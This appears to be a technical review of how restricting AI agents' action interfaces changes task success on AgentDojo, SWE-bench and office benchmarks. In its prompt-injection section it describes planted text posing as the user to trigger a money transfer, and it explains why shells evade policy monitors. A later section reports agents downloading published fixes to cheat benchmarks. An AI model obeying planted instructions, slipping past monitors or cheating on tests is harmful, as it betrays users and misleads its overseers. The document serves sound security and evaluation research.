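# How much task success AI agents lose or gain under restricted action interfaces

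## What an action interface is and how the cost of restricting it is measured

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that carries out the model's requests. The model itself only produces text, so the agent affects the world only through the commands, tools and programs that its designers have connected to it. These make up its action interface. One agent may have a shell, a command line such as bash on which it can run any program, while another may have only a dozen functions for reading mail and booking meetings.

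Some designers restrict an action interface to help the model, by giving it commands that suit it and removing those it tends to misuse. Others do so to limit the damage when the model makes a mistake or somebody tricks it. Either kind of restriction can raise or lower the number of legitimate tasks the agent finishes. Researchers measure the change by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the restriction.

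### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the loop that nearly all agents run. The software sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model outputs either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request to call one tool with particular arguments. The software then runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, a user asks for failing tests to be fixed. The model requests a shell command that runs the tests, the software runs it and returns three failures, and the model then requests to read the source files. Because the software executes the tool calls, it can also refuse them.

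Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. With a shell, the agent might read the file, find the account number and the amount, and write a short script that submits a payment to the bank's web service. It could use one command or twenty, in any programming language installed on the machine, and it could also run programs unrelated to the bill.

A typed tool catalogue is a fixed list of functions with named arguments, and the agent may act only by calling them. Here the model calls `read_file`, sees the text of the bill, and only then decides to call `send_money` with a recipient and an amount.

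A fixed plan removes that last choice. The agent writes its whole program of actions before it reads any data from outside. The bill task allows this, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out, because the user's request alone is enough to predict both calls. The plan might look like this:

```
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
payee, amount = extract(bill, "account and amount due")
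send_money(recipient=payee, amount=amount)
```

The function `extract` stands for a second model that has no tools and can only return the two values. The text of the bill determines what goes into the payment, but it cannot add a third call.

Programmatic tool calling is a hybrid in which the model writes a program that can act on the outside world only by calling tools from a typed catalogue. The program can loop over a hundred invoices in one step, which would take a hundred separate requests if the model called the tools directly.

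### Three senses of "narrow"

People may call an interface narrow because it has few tools, because it allows few effects, or because a program can easily check each action before it runs. An interface often has some of these properties but not others. Bash is a single tool, but an agent can use it to delete files, open network connections and write new programs, so an ordinary shell is narrow only in its number of tools.

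A tool that runs arbitrary code is also hard to check. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast `send_money(recipient, amount)`, whose arguments make the effect of the call explicit, with `run_python(source)`, where a checker would have to analyse an arbitrary program to find out what the call will do. They ran into this problem on Toolathlon, a benchmark that gives agents more than 600 tools. A handful of what they call "almighty tools" would have made any policy on the other tools ineffective, so they banned the tool that runs Python and required every policy to list the terminal commands it permits.

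Designers can limit what a shell can reach without changing the tool by putting it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little in it worth damaging. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, did something similar for one of their two office benchmarks, using a shell that restricted access to the file system, stripped out environment variables and limited execution. The agent could still run programs that no checker could easily predict, but those programs had less to act on. In programmatic tool calling, the model also writes free-form code, but the runtime in that study offered no shell, and the code could affect things outside the runtime only through typed functions, whose arguments a checker can inspect.

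Some arguments to the same tool are easier to check than others. When an agent calls a tool to send an email, a program can compare the recipient with a list of permitted addresses. Checking whether the body of the email faithfully summarises a document requires interpreting its meaning, so Tiffany and colleagues had to give such checks to another language model, which an attacker may be able to fool.

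### Prompt injection and the check before a call

A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and has no formal way to tell them apart. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this, called prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a bill, and the model may act on them as though they came from the user. For example, below the amount due, the December bill might carry a message that claims to come from the user and asks for a large transfer to another account before the bill is paid. The attack text that worked best in the paper's tests similarly posed as an important message from the user, addressed the model by name, and allowed the original task to go ahead afterwards.

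How much the attacker gains depends on the interface. With a shell, the planted text can trigger anything the machine can do. With the catalogue, it can trigger any function in the list. With the fixed plan, it cannot add a call, although a forged account number in the bill would still be used in the payment as ordinary data.

The usual remedy comes from older computer security, where engineers put a reference monitor between a program and the resources it uses. In an agent, the monitor checks each tool request against a policy, a rule enforced outside the model that says which actions are allowed. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy in Tiffany and colleagues' example requires the agent to read the invoices before paying, fixes the vendor as Acme, and checks the amount against what the agent read. The monitor does not have to recognise an injection or depend on the model behaving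 correctly, but every action must pass through it, and it can only enforce rules about things it can check, which is why a shell is so hard to monitor.

Task success also depends on what happens after a call is refused. In Costa and colleagues' formal loop, a call that breaks the policy aborts the run. Tiffany and colleagues' monitor instead returns the reason for the refusal so the agent can try another approach.

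### Utility, utility cost and attack success rate

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues report it both without attacks (benign utility) and with them, where a task counts only if the agent finishes it without harmful side effects. The utility loss from a restriction is utility without the restriction minus utility with it, in percentage points, for the same model and tasks. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks unrestricted and 74% restricted loses 6 points. If the restriction helps, the loss is negative.

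The attack success rate is the share of tested attacks in which the attacker achieves their goal. A low rate does not by itself show that an agent is good, since an agent that never does anything has a rate of zero. The original AgentDojo results contain a milder case. The model Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in about 1% of cases, against 48% for GPT-4o, but it also completed only 25% of the users' tasks, against 69%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection gets them to attempt it, so a low rate may reflect a lack of ability rather than security.

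The rate also depends on who is attacking and how. If experimenters plant a fixed set of texts and count how many attacks succeed, the result reflects both the strength of the interface and the model's own resistance to those texts. Tiffany and colleagues remove the model's resistance from the measurement by assuming a hijacked agent that proposes whatever actions the attacker wants. They then check whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. By that standard, an unrestricted agent blocks 0% of attacks, however well its model resists injections in practice, so figures from the two methods should not be compared directly.

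### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on security restrictions comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings in which an agent does errands for a user through typed tools. The first version had this make-up:

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
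| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The benchmark pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gives 629 attack cases. It has grown since, and Tiffany and colleagues count 949 pairings in the full cross-product. They include pairs in which the user's task never touches attacker-controlled text, because they assume the agent has already been hijacked.

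Ordinary code decides success by checking the state of the simulated world afterwards, for example whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark also runs the attacker's goals as if the user had asked for them, to establish whether an agent can achieve them at all. Costa and colleagues reviewed by hand the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful and found that the policy had blocked the harmful call in some of them.

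The tasks are short, averaging about three and a half steps by Li and colleagues' count, with some 20 tools available. An agent can plan nearly all of the tasks from the request alone, which favors some restrictions over others.

### What a difference of a few tasks is worth

With 97 tasks, one task is worth about 1 percentage point. That makes results look more precise than they are. The 97 tasks stand in for a much larger set of errands that a user might want done, and another sample of 97 would have given another score. If an agent's true success rate is *p* and the benchmark has *N* tasks, the standard error of the measured rate is

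√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*).

At 80% success on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 97), or about 4 points, so a 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same formula to HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions, and also reports 4 points, at 50% success. If two agents' scores are compared as though they came from different sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 5.7 points for AgentDojo. The difference must then exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a restriction could make an agent fail ten more of the 97 tasks without the loss being detected.

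The remedy is a paired comparison. Both agents attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so only the tasks on which they differ carry information. Say the restricted agent fails *L* tasks that the unrestricted one solved, and solves *G* tasks that the unrestricted one failed. The utility cost is (*L* − *G*)/*N*, with a standard error of

√(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²/*N*) / *N*.

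With five losses and one gain on 97 tasks, the cost is 4.1 points and the standard error is 2.5, less than half the unpaired figure. The difference is still too small to rule out chance. When so few tasks differ, an exact calculation is safer than the standard error formula. If the restriction made no difference, each differing task would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Five out of five would then go the same way about 6% of the time, and six out of six about 3% of the time. A single run on AgentDojo therefore needs at least six losses, even with no gains, to pass the 5% threshold. Tiffany and colleagues report that their policies cost between one and five of the 97 tasks, depending on the model, with one run per task. None of the four results passes the threshold on its own, though all four are losses.

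Mak and colleagues show what pairing buys on a larger scale. On one of their benchmarks, a single interface's score carries an interval of about 6 points either way. When they compare a shell plus a typed catalogue with a shell alone, task by task, 282 of 348 pairs tie and the interval on the difference shrinks to about 2.5 points either way. (Pooling two models accounts for some of that.)

An unchanged agent's score also varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which should make its output repeatable, did not remove the variation. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 3.4 points on 97 if the tasks were equally variable.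 *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran coding agents three times each and made six comparisons, each using the same model for all agents. In four of them, the gap between the best and worst agent was about the size of the gap between two runs of one agent. Averaging over repeated runs makes much smaller differences detectable. In Wang's HumanEval example, pairing alone lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

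Attack results need one more correction because the 949 pairings reuse the same 97 tasks. A task that exposes the agent to one attack is likely to expose it to the next, so the pairings hold less information than 949 independent trials would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related cases as a group. These can be more than three times the naive errors, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations. The AgentDojo paper gives GPT-4o a benign utility of 69.00%, plus or minus 3.61 points. That interval is right for 629 independent cases, and 434 out of 629 is 69.00%, while no whole number of tasks out of 97 gives that figure. But without an attack there are only 97 different tasks to solve, for which the interval would be about 9 points either way.

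### What else can move the score

Better statistics do not help if the two agents differ in more than their interface. The most common other difference is the prompt. A restriction usually comes with new instructions to the model, which can themselves raise or lower task success. One defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested with GPT-4o repeats the user's request after every tool call, without removing any tools or blocking any actions. Benign utility rose from 69% to 86%, presumably because the repetition kept the model on its task. If a restriction came with similar wording, a study could wrongly credit the restriction with a gain that came from the wording. Mak and colleagues kept the base prompt constant across their interfaces, but they still added guidance for programmatic tool calling.

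The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Costa and colleagues report that their planner, FIDES, completes on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both run with policy checks. Averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, FIDES completes 50% of tasks with the checks and the basic planner completes 42%. Without the checks, the basic planner completes 84%. FIDES with checks is therefore 8 percentage points better than a cruder way of enforcing the same rules, and 34 points worse than no enforcement. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the second measures how much task success is lost by enforcing the rules.

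The measured loss can also depend on how complete the catalogue is. One benchmark in Mak and colleagues' study came without typed tools, so they wrote 60. These cover the services that the tasks need but not every function that a shell can reach. If an agent does worse with the catalogue than with a shell, some of the shortfall may come from missing functions rather than from using a catalogue, and a more complete catalogue would remove that part.

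Finally, these measurements become outdated quickly as models improve. The FIDES averages come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using instructions tuned for it. When the researchers switched to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and changed nothing else, utility in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%, because o1 handled the unfamiliar mechanism better. A loss measured on an old model may therefore come mostly from that model's difficulty using the interface. Better models won't eliminate all of the loss, since a policy that forbids an action the task requires will stop any model that follows it.

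Many of these experiments are motivated by the suspicion that any interface rich enough to be useful also lets a hijacked agent bypass its restrictions. Is that true of the interfaces people have built and tested, or can some of them keep most of their utility while preventing the attacker from achieving their goals?

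## Curated commands and raw shells for coding agents

Studies of coding agents produced some of the first careful measurements of how an action interface affects task success. A shell is a natural baseline because a programmer can do almost any job from one, and a project's own tests can show whether the job succeeded. In 2024 a team at Princeton University found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo fixed clearly more bugs with a shell and a small set of commands designed for language models than with a shell alone. The team called such commands, together with the feedback they return, an agent-computer interface. Because the agent kept its shell, the result does not show that a narrower interface makes a better agent. Most of the newer models that researchers have tested do about as well with a shell alone.

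### SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a test for language models, starting from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

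For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It must change the code without seeing the tests used to evaluate the change. A task counts as solved if the tests for the issue now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The human fixes average 33 lines in fewer than two files, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

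The first models to attempt SWE-bench wrote each fix in one go, using files picked out by a search program, with no agent loop. Claude 2, the best of them, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Because the full benchmark is expensive to run, Jimenez and colleagues also released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained and mostly bug fixes.

### The SWE-agent interface

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave a model a Linux computer and let it work step by step. They found that models had trouble with ordinary shell commands. Printing a file with `cat` could fill the model's context, the limited text it can process at once. Searching with `grep` could return many irrelevant lines. Editing with `sed` required fiddly arguments and produced no output to show whether the edit had worked.

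The team added commands that avoid these problems. An agent repairing a bug might issue the following:

```
search_dir "general_sum_even"
open solvers/diophantine.py 404
edit 404:407
    (replacement lines)
end_of_edit
python reproduce.py
```

The search command looks for a term in every file under a directory and summarises the matches. If there are more than 50 results, it returns none of them and suggests a more specific query.

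`open` shows a 100-line window of a file with line numbers, the file's path, and the number of lines above and below. The agent can scroll the window or jump to a line. With `sed`, it would have to work out the next range of lines each time.

`edit` replaces a range of lines and shows the result. The software also runs a linter, which checks source code for mistakes. If the edit introduces a syntax error, bad indentation or an undefined name, the software undoes it and returns the error message, the code as it would have looked after the edit, and the original code. In development, the team found that all three parts helped. For example, the model repeated the same faulty command more often when it wasn't shown the edited code.

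The software also trims the history, showing the model the last five command outputs in full and a single line for each earlier one. The prompt also includes a demonstration, a complete record of an agent fixing another bug.

The syntax check can reject one step of a valid multi-step edit. Yang and colleagues give the example of removing an argument from a function whose body still uses it. If the agent deletes the argument from the header first, the body refers to an undefined name, and the software undoes the edit. The agent has to remove the argument from the body first or change everything at once. It can't change everything at once if the function is too long for the 100-line window.

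### How large the gain was in 2024

Yang and colleagues compared this interface with a plain shell on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-4 Turbo and a budget of $4 per task. They ran both agents with and without the demonstration:

| GPT-4 Turbo, 300 tasks | With demonstration | Without demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 11.0% | 7.3% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Difference | 7.0 points | 9.0 points |

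The best-known figure from the paper, a gain of 10.7 points, compares SWE-agent with a demonstration (18.0%) to the shell without one (7.33%), so it includes the effect of the demonstration as well as that of the interface. The 64% relative increase that the team reports elsewhere in the paper uses the shell agent with a demonstration as its baseline. The like-for-like gain is 7 points when both agents get the demonstration and 9 points when neither does.

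The 7-point difference amounts to 21 tasks. Even if the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the result depends on a single model, and the team had fitted the interface to it. They watched GPT-4 Turbo fail on development tasks, changed the commands, and tried several settings on 37 further tasks. The agent solved 10.8% of those tasks with a 200-line viewer and 15.1% with a 100-line viewer. The team adapted the shell baseline from an earlier framework. Some of the 7 points may therefore come from tuning.

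The team then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Change to the interface | Tasks solved | Change from 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Full history instead of last five outputs | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| 30-line viewer | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Search shows results one by one | 12.0% | −6.0 |
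| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |

The edit command mattered most. Without it, the agent solved slightly fewer tasks than the plain shell agent with a demonstration, even though it still had the search commands and the viewer. GPT-4 Turbo had trouble editing even with the command. On the full benchmark, 52% of its runs included at least one edit that the syntax check rejected. The model eventually made a valid edit 90.5% of the time when it tried, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. Since failed edits tended to lead to more failures, catching errors early plausibly helped.

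The one-by-one search imitated the "find next" function of a text editor. The agent solved 12.0% of tasks with it, compared with 15.7% with no search commands at all. When a search had many matches, the agent tended to call `next` until it had looked at every one, which used up its budget or its context. The difference is only 11 tasks, which could be chance if the scores came from separate samples, but the behaviour in the transcripts makes a real effect believable.

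In all of these variants, SWE-agent ran on top of Linux and the model could still use ordinary shell commands at any time. In solved tasks, `python` was one of its two most frequent actions from the fifth step on. The syntax check applied only to the `edit` command, so the agent could have written the same faulty code to the file with a shell redirect. SWE-agent is therefore no safer than bash for containing a hijacked agent. The 7-point gain came from giving better commands to a 2024 model that already had a full shell, so it doesn't show that an agent can lose abilities without losing task success.

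### The same team drops its commands

In 2025 the group behind SWE-agent released a much simpler agent, mini-SWE-agent. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is bash. Each command runs in a fresh process, so a change of directory does not carry over to the next command. The full history stays in the prompt, although this had earlier reduced GPT-4 Turbo's score by 3 points. Lieret and Jimenez (2026) report in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* that the agent solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers. They now consider much of the earlier tooling unnecessary because models have become more capable.

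We can't tell how much the interface contributed to the rise from 11% to 74%, because the model and the tasks both changed. The SWE-bench leaderboard's maintainers use mini-SWE-agent to compare models rather than interfaces, running each model under the same simple conditions. Even for that purpose, they warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of the agent may not be comparable. Version 1 extracted the command from the model's text, while version 2 has the model request it through a formal tool call.

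Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more informative. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses. A harness is all the software around a model, including its instructions, tools and handling of history. The three were mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. The last two add typed tools for reading, searching and editing files. Four of the models also attempted 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over those four, Claude Code's solve rate was 0.2 percentage points higher than mini-SWE-agent's, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points lower to 1.2 higher. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning one harness.

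Some individual models showed large effects that are not visible in the average. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 9 points below mini-SWE-agent on the large task set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Testing either model alone would have led to a confident but misleading conclusion about harnesses. The deficit with Qwen may have little to do with tools, because it coincided with replies that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not let the model continue.

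Swapping harnesses changes the instructions and the handling of history as well as the tools. Even if the scores are equal, the tools may have helped while another change hurt.

### One tool that runs code

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, changed the tools while keeping the harness and prompts the same. They tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.5. Each agent ran with three sets of tools:

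- its usual tools for reading, searching and editing files, plus a shell
- a shell and read-only browsing tools, without the editing tools
- a single tool called `execute_code`, which runs Python or bash in a session that persists between calls

The agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench and 93 new computation tasks, such as processing data or running a numerical method. They tried each task three times with each set of tools. To prevent cheating, the researchers deleted each SWE-bench project's version history, which might have contained the fix, and added the hidden tests only after the agent finished.

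Pass rates differed by less than 3 points across the three sets of tools, for both agents and both kinds of task, but costs differed much more. The table compares `execute_code` with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the usual tools on SWE-bench and the shell with browsing tools on the computation tasks. Cost is the price of the tokens used, adjusted for caching.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost | Cost difference significant? |
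|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% | Yes |
| Computation | Codex CLI | +2.5 points | −6.7% | No |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% | No |
| SWE-bench | Codex CLI | +0.3 points | −19.9% | Yes |

None of the differences in pass rate is statistically significant. Yang, Yu and Desell call pass rates "invariant" across the tools, which is a little too strong. For Claude Code on SWE-bench, the reported p-value of 0.47 implies a standard error of somewhat over 2 points, so a true loss of 5 points would still fit the data. The computation tasks also left almost no room for a difference, because Claude Code usually solved 92 of the 93 with every set of tools, and Codex usually solved 89.

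The researchers traced the costs to three causes, one of which is edit friction. Claude Code can make a change in a single call with its usual editing tool, but with `execute_code` it has to write a Python script. As a result, it wrote 40% more output on SWE-bench. The extra output grew with the amount of code it had to change, from about 2,650 tokens per task on the half of the tasks with smaller changes to about 6,400 on the other half.

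Failed runs account for most of the rest of Claude Code's extra cost. On the 49 SWE-bench tasks that it usually solved with every set of tools, `execute_code` cost 4.1% more, compared with 14.4% overall. An agent that cannot solve a task tends to keep trying, and an awkward interface makes each attempt more expensive. In 2024, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues also found that SWE-agent's failed runs were longer, averaging 21 steps, while its successful runs had a median of 12.

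Codex saved money by batching tool calls. It called the model about 18 times per SWE-bench task with either its usual tools or `execute_code`, but made only 17 tool calls with `execute_code`, down from 23, because one script could do several lookups. The scripts also selected what to print, which shortened the longest outputs. The 99th-percentile output was under 17,000 characters with `execute_code`, compared with about 40,000, the shell tool's limit, with the usual tools. Because the agent loop sends earlier outputs back to the model at each step, shorter outputs reduce the input to every later step, and Codex's input fell by 25%. Claude Code did not batch its calls this way and made slightly more of them with `execute_code`, 30 instead of 28.

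Giving an agent fewer tools does not by itself save money. With Codex on SWE-bench, the shell with browsing tools was the most expensive of the three sets, costing 4.8% more than the usual tools. Codex has no setting to disable its editing tool, so the researchers told the model in the prompt not to use it, but it sometimes did anyway. In 110 SWE-bench run logs, they counted 344 uses of the editing tool with the usual tools, 7 with the shell and browsing tools, and 4 with `execute_code`.

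Like bash, `execute_code` limits the number of tools but still lets the agent run arbitrary programs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that current coding agents do not need many tools, but it does not measure how much task success they would lose if they could no longer run arbitrary programs.

### Which models still benefit from curated commands

Curated commands still help some weaker models. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared bash alone with bash plus seven typed tools for files, searches and web pages, all in the same harness. They tested three sizes of the Nemotron-3 model and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and a set of command-line tasks. The typed tools raised the success of models that were poor at bash. Models that were good at bash did as well without them and at much lower cost, especially on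 the command-line tasks.

This fits the history of SWE-agent, since GPT-4 Turbo struggled with `sed` and current models mostly do not. It is less clear which part of the tools helps the weaker models. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the typed editing tools also check that the agent has read a file before changing it, and report syntax errors after each edit. An agent that edits through bash gets neither, so some of the benefit may come from these checks, as seems to have happened in 2024.

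Editing commands have survived in a reduced form. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a typical setup of bash plus one editing tool. Anthropic's and Qwen's models use an editor that replaces one string with another, while OpenAI's GPT models use a command that applies a patch. The tools probably differ because each company trains its models on a particular format. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. An interface can thus reduce task success simply because it is unfamiliar, and training could remove that loss.

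There is also some evidence that stronger models gain from special commands if they write the commands themselves. The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) starts with a shell and can save scripts as new tools while it works, such as a small program that analyses Go code. On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, it solved 76% of tasks, compared with 62% when it could not create tools. When it could still create tools but was not prompted to reflect on whether one would help, it solved 64%, which suggests that the prompt was responsible for much of the gain. The scores are all even percentages, which would fit a subset of 50 tasks, where a 14-point gain is only seven tasks. An agent needs broad power to write and run its own tools, so a strict interface would rule out this benefit.

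### What flawed benchmarks do to these comparisons

Most of these comparisons use SWE-bench tasks, and confidence in those tasks fell sharply in 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests depended on details that the issue never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

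The other problem was that the models had memorized some of the fixes, because the tasks come from public code, which companies use to train their models. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so given only the task's ID.

High scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore poor evidence of how well a model would handle unfamiliar code. Memorization may have raised mini-SWE-agent's 74%, as well as the scores of agents with more tools. Comparing two interfaces with the same model is safer, because the faulty tests and the model's memories are the same for both. But these problems still make a difference between interfaces harder to detect. A better interface cannot help if no correct solution can pass the tests, and a model that remembers the fix hardly needs a search command. If a better interface added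 5 points on sound tasks but made no difference on the other 40% of the benchmark, the measured gain would be only 3 points.

A tie between interfaces is less reassuring when few tasks can show a difference. In Yang, Yu and Desell's experiment, Claude Code had the same outcome in all nine attempts at 74% of the SWE-bench tasks, and Codex at 79%, so only the remaining tasks could show any effect of the tools. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audits and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Interface comparisons would benefit from the same practice, because a real benefit from an interface should grow when the faulty tasks are removed.

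Changing the interface can also change how easily an agent cheats. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs they downloaded the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network. When fixes are available online, a restriction can lower the benchmark score without making the agent worse at solving the tasks itself.

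OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A revised version has since appeared, with similar results for interfaces. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three models on 642 tasks, each with bash alone and with two harnesses that add structured tools. Harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for model and 32% for task. One model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one of the harnesses with structured tools. Bash also did not always use fewer tokens. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with bash and 1.3 million with that same harness.

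Agents did no better on longer jobs with richer tools. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of coding requests, and compared mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a bare shell, with three harnesses that offer more tools. None of the three raised any model's pass rate. In five of the twelve comparisons, the 95% interval for the change in pass rate lay entirely below zero, so the agent did worse with the richer harness.

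## Fixed tool catalogues and shells in office work

Nearly all the coding agents in these experiments could run arbitrary programs, so their results give little idea of what an agent loses without that ability. Office work is a better test because much of it is reading files, sending messages and updating records, and designers can write a typed function for each of these. In 2026 Mak and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, compared agents that had only a shell with agents that had only a typed catalogue. The catalogue agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 points lower on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a software company, and 4.8 to 7.4 points lower on APEX-Agents, which is mostly document analysis.

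### The two benchmarks

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small company that uses GitLab for code, ownCloud for files, Plane for project tracking and RocketChat for messages. Language models play the coworkers, and the agent sometimes has to message them for information missing from the task description. In one task, the agent screens résumés in ownCloud against hiring requirements in RocketChat. In another, it downloads a database's source code, builds it and starts the database server.

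Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points. Short Python programs verify most of them by inspecting the services and the agent's files, and a language model grades the less structured results. Xu and colleagues scored a task as

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three of four points therefore scores 0.375. Mak and colleagues report an "effort-weighted checkpoint rate" instead, along with the pass rate, which is the share of tasks completed in full. They ran 174 of the 175 tasks and repaired some faults in the simulation, such as coworkers who missed messages.

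For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had bankers, consultants and lawyers act out projects for five to ten days each. The emails, spreadsheets and reports from these projects make up 33 "worlds" averaging 166 files each, and the experts wrote 480 tasks about them. One task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from a separate file. A language model grades each answer against a list of up to ten criteria. The score is the fraction of criteria met, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. The grading model agreed with human graders on 98.5% of 747 criteria, and Mak and colleagues used a grader derived from it.

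### Five interfaces compared

Mak and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with five interfaces:

- a typed catalogue, with 60 functions on TheAgentCompany and 20 on APEX-Agents
- programmatic tool calling over the same catalogue
- a shell
- a shell and the catalogue
- a shell and a permanent folder where the agent could save scripts for later tasks

The table gives the scores in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets.

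| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed catalogue | 44.9 (38.7–51.0) | 45.3 (39.3–51.3) | 41.1 (37.4–44.8) | 39.8 (36.1–43.4) |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9 (46.8–59.1) | 45.1 (39.2–51.2) | 40.1 (36.5–43.7) | 37.8 (34.2–41.5) |
| Shell | 69.4 (63.7–74.9) | 67.1 (61.4–72.7) | 48.5 (44.9–52.2) | 44.6 (40.8–48.3) |
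| Shell and catalogue | 67.2 (61.3–73.0) | 66.3 (60.3–72.2) | 47.2 (43.5–50.8) | 45.5 (41.8–49.3) |
| Shell and saved scripts | 67.1 (61.2–72.7) | 66.4 (61.0–71.8) | 46.9 (43.3–50.7) | 45.9 (42.2–49.7) |

For GPT-5.5 on APEX-Agents, the intervals for the shell and the catalogue overlap. The paired comparison, which pools the two models, is clearer: the shell leads by 6.2 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 8.7. On TheAgentCompany it leads by 24.6 points, with an interval from 20.6 to 29.0. There the shell agent did better in 161 of 348 pairs of runs and worse in only 15. (The 24.6 is higher than either model's own difference, presumably because the paired average counts all tasks equally while the headline score weights them by effort.)

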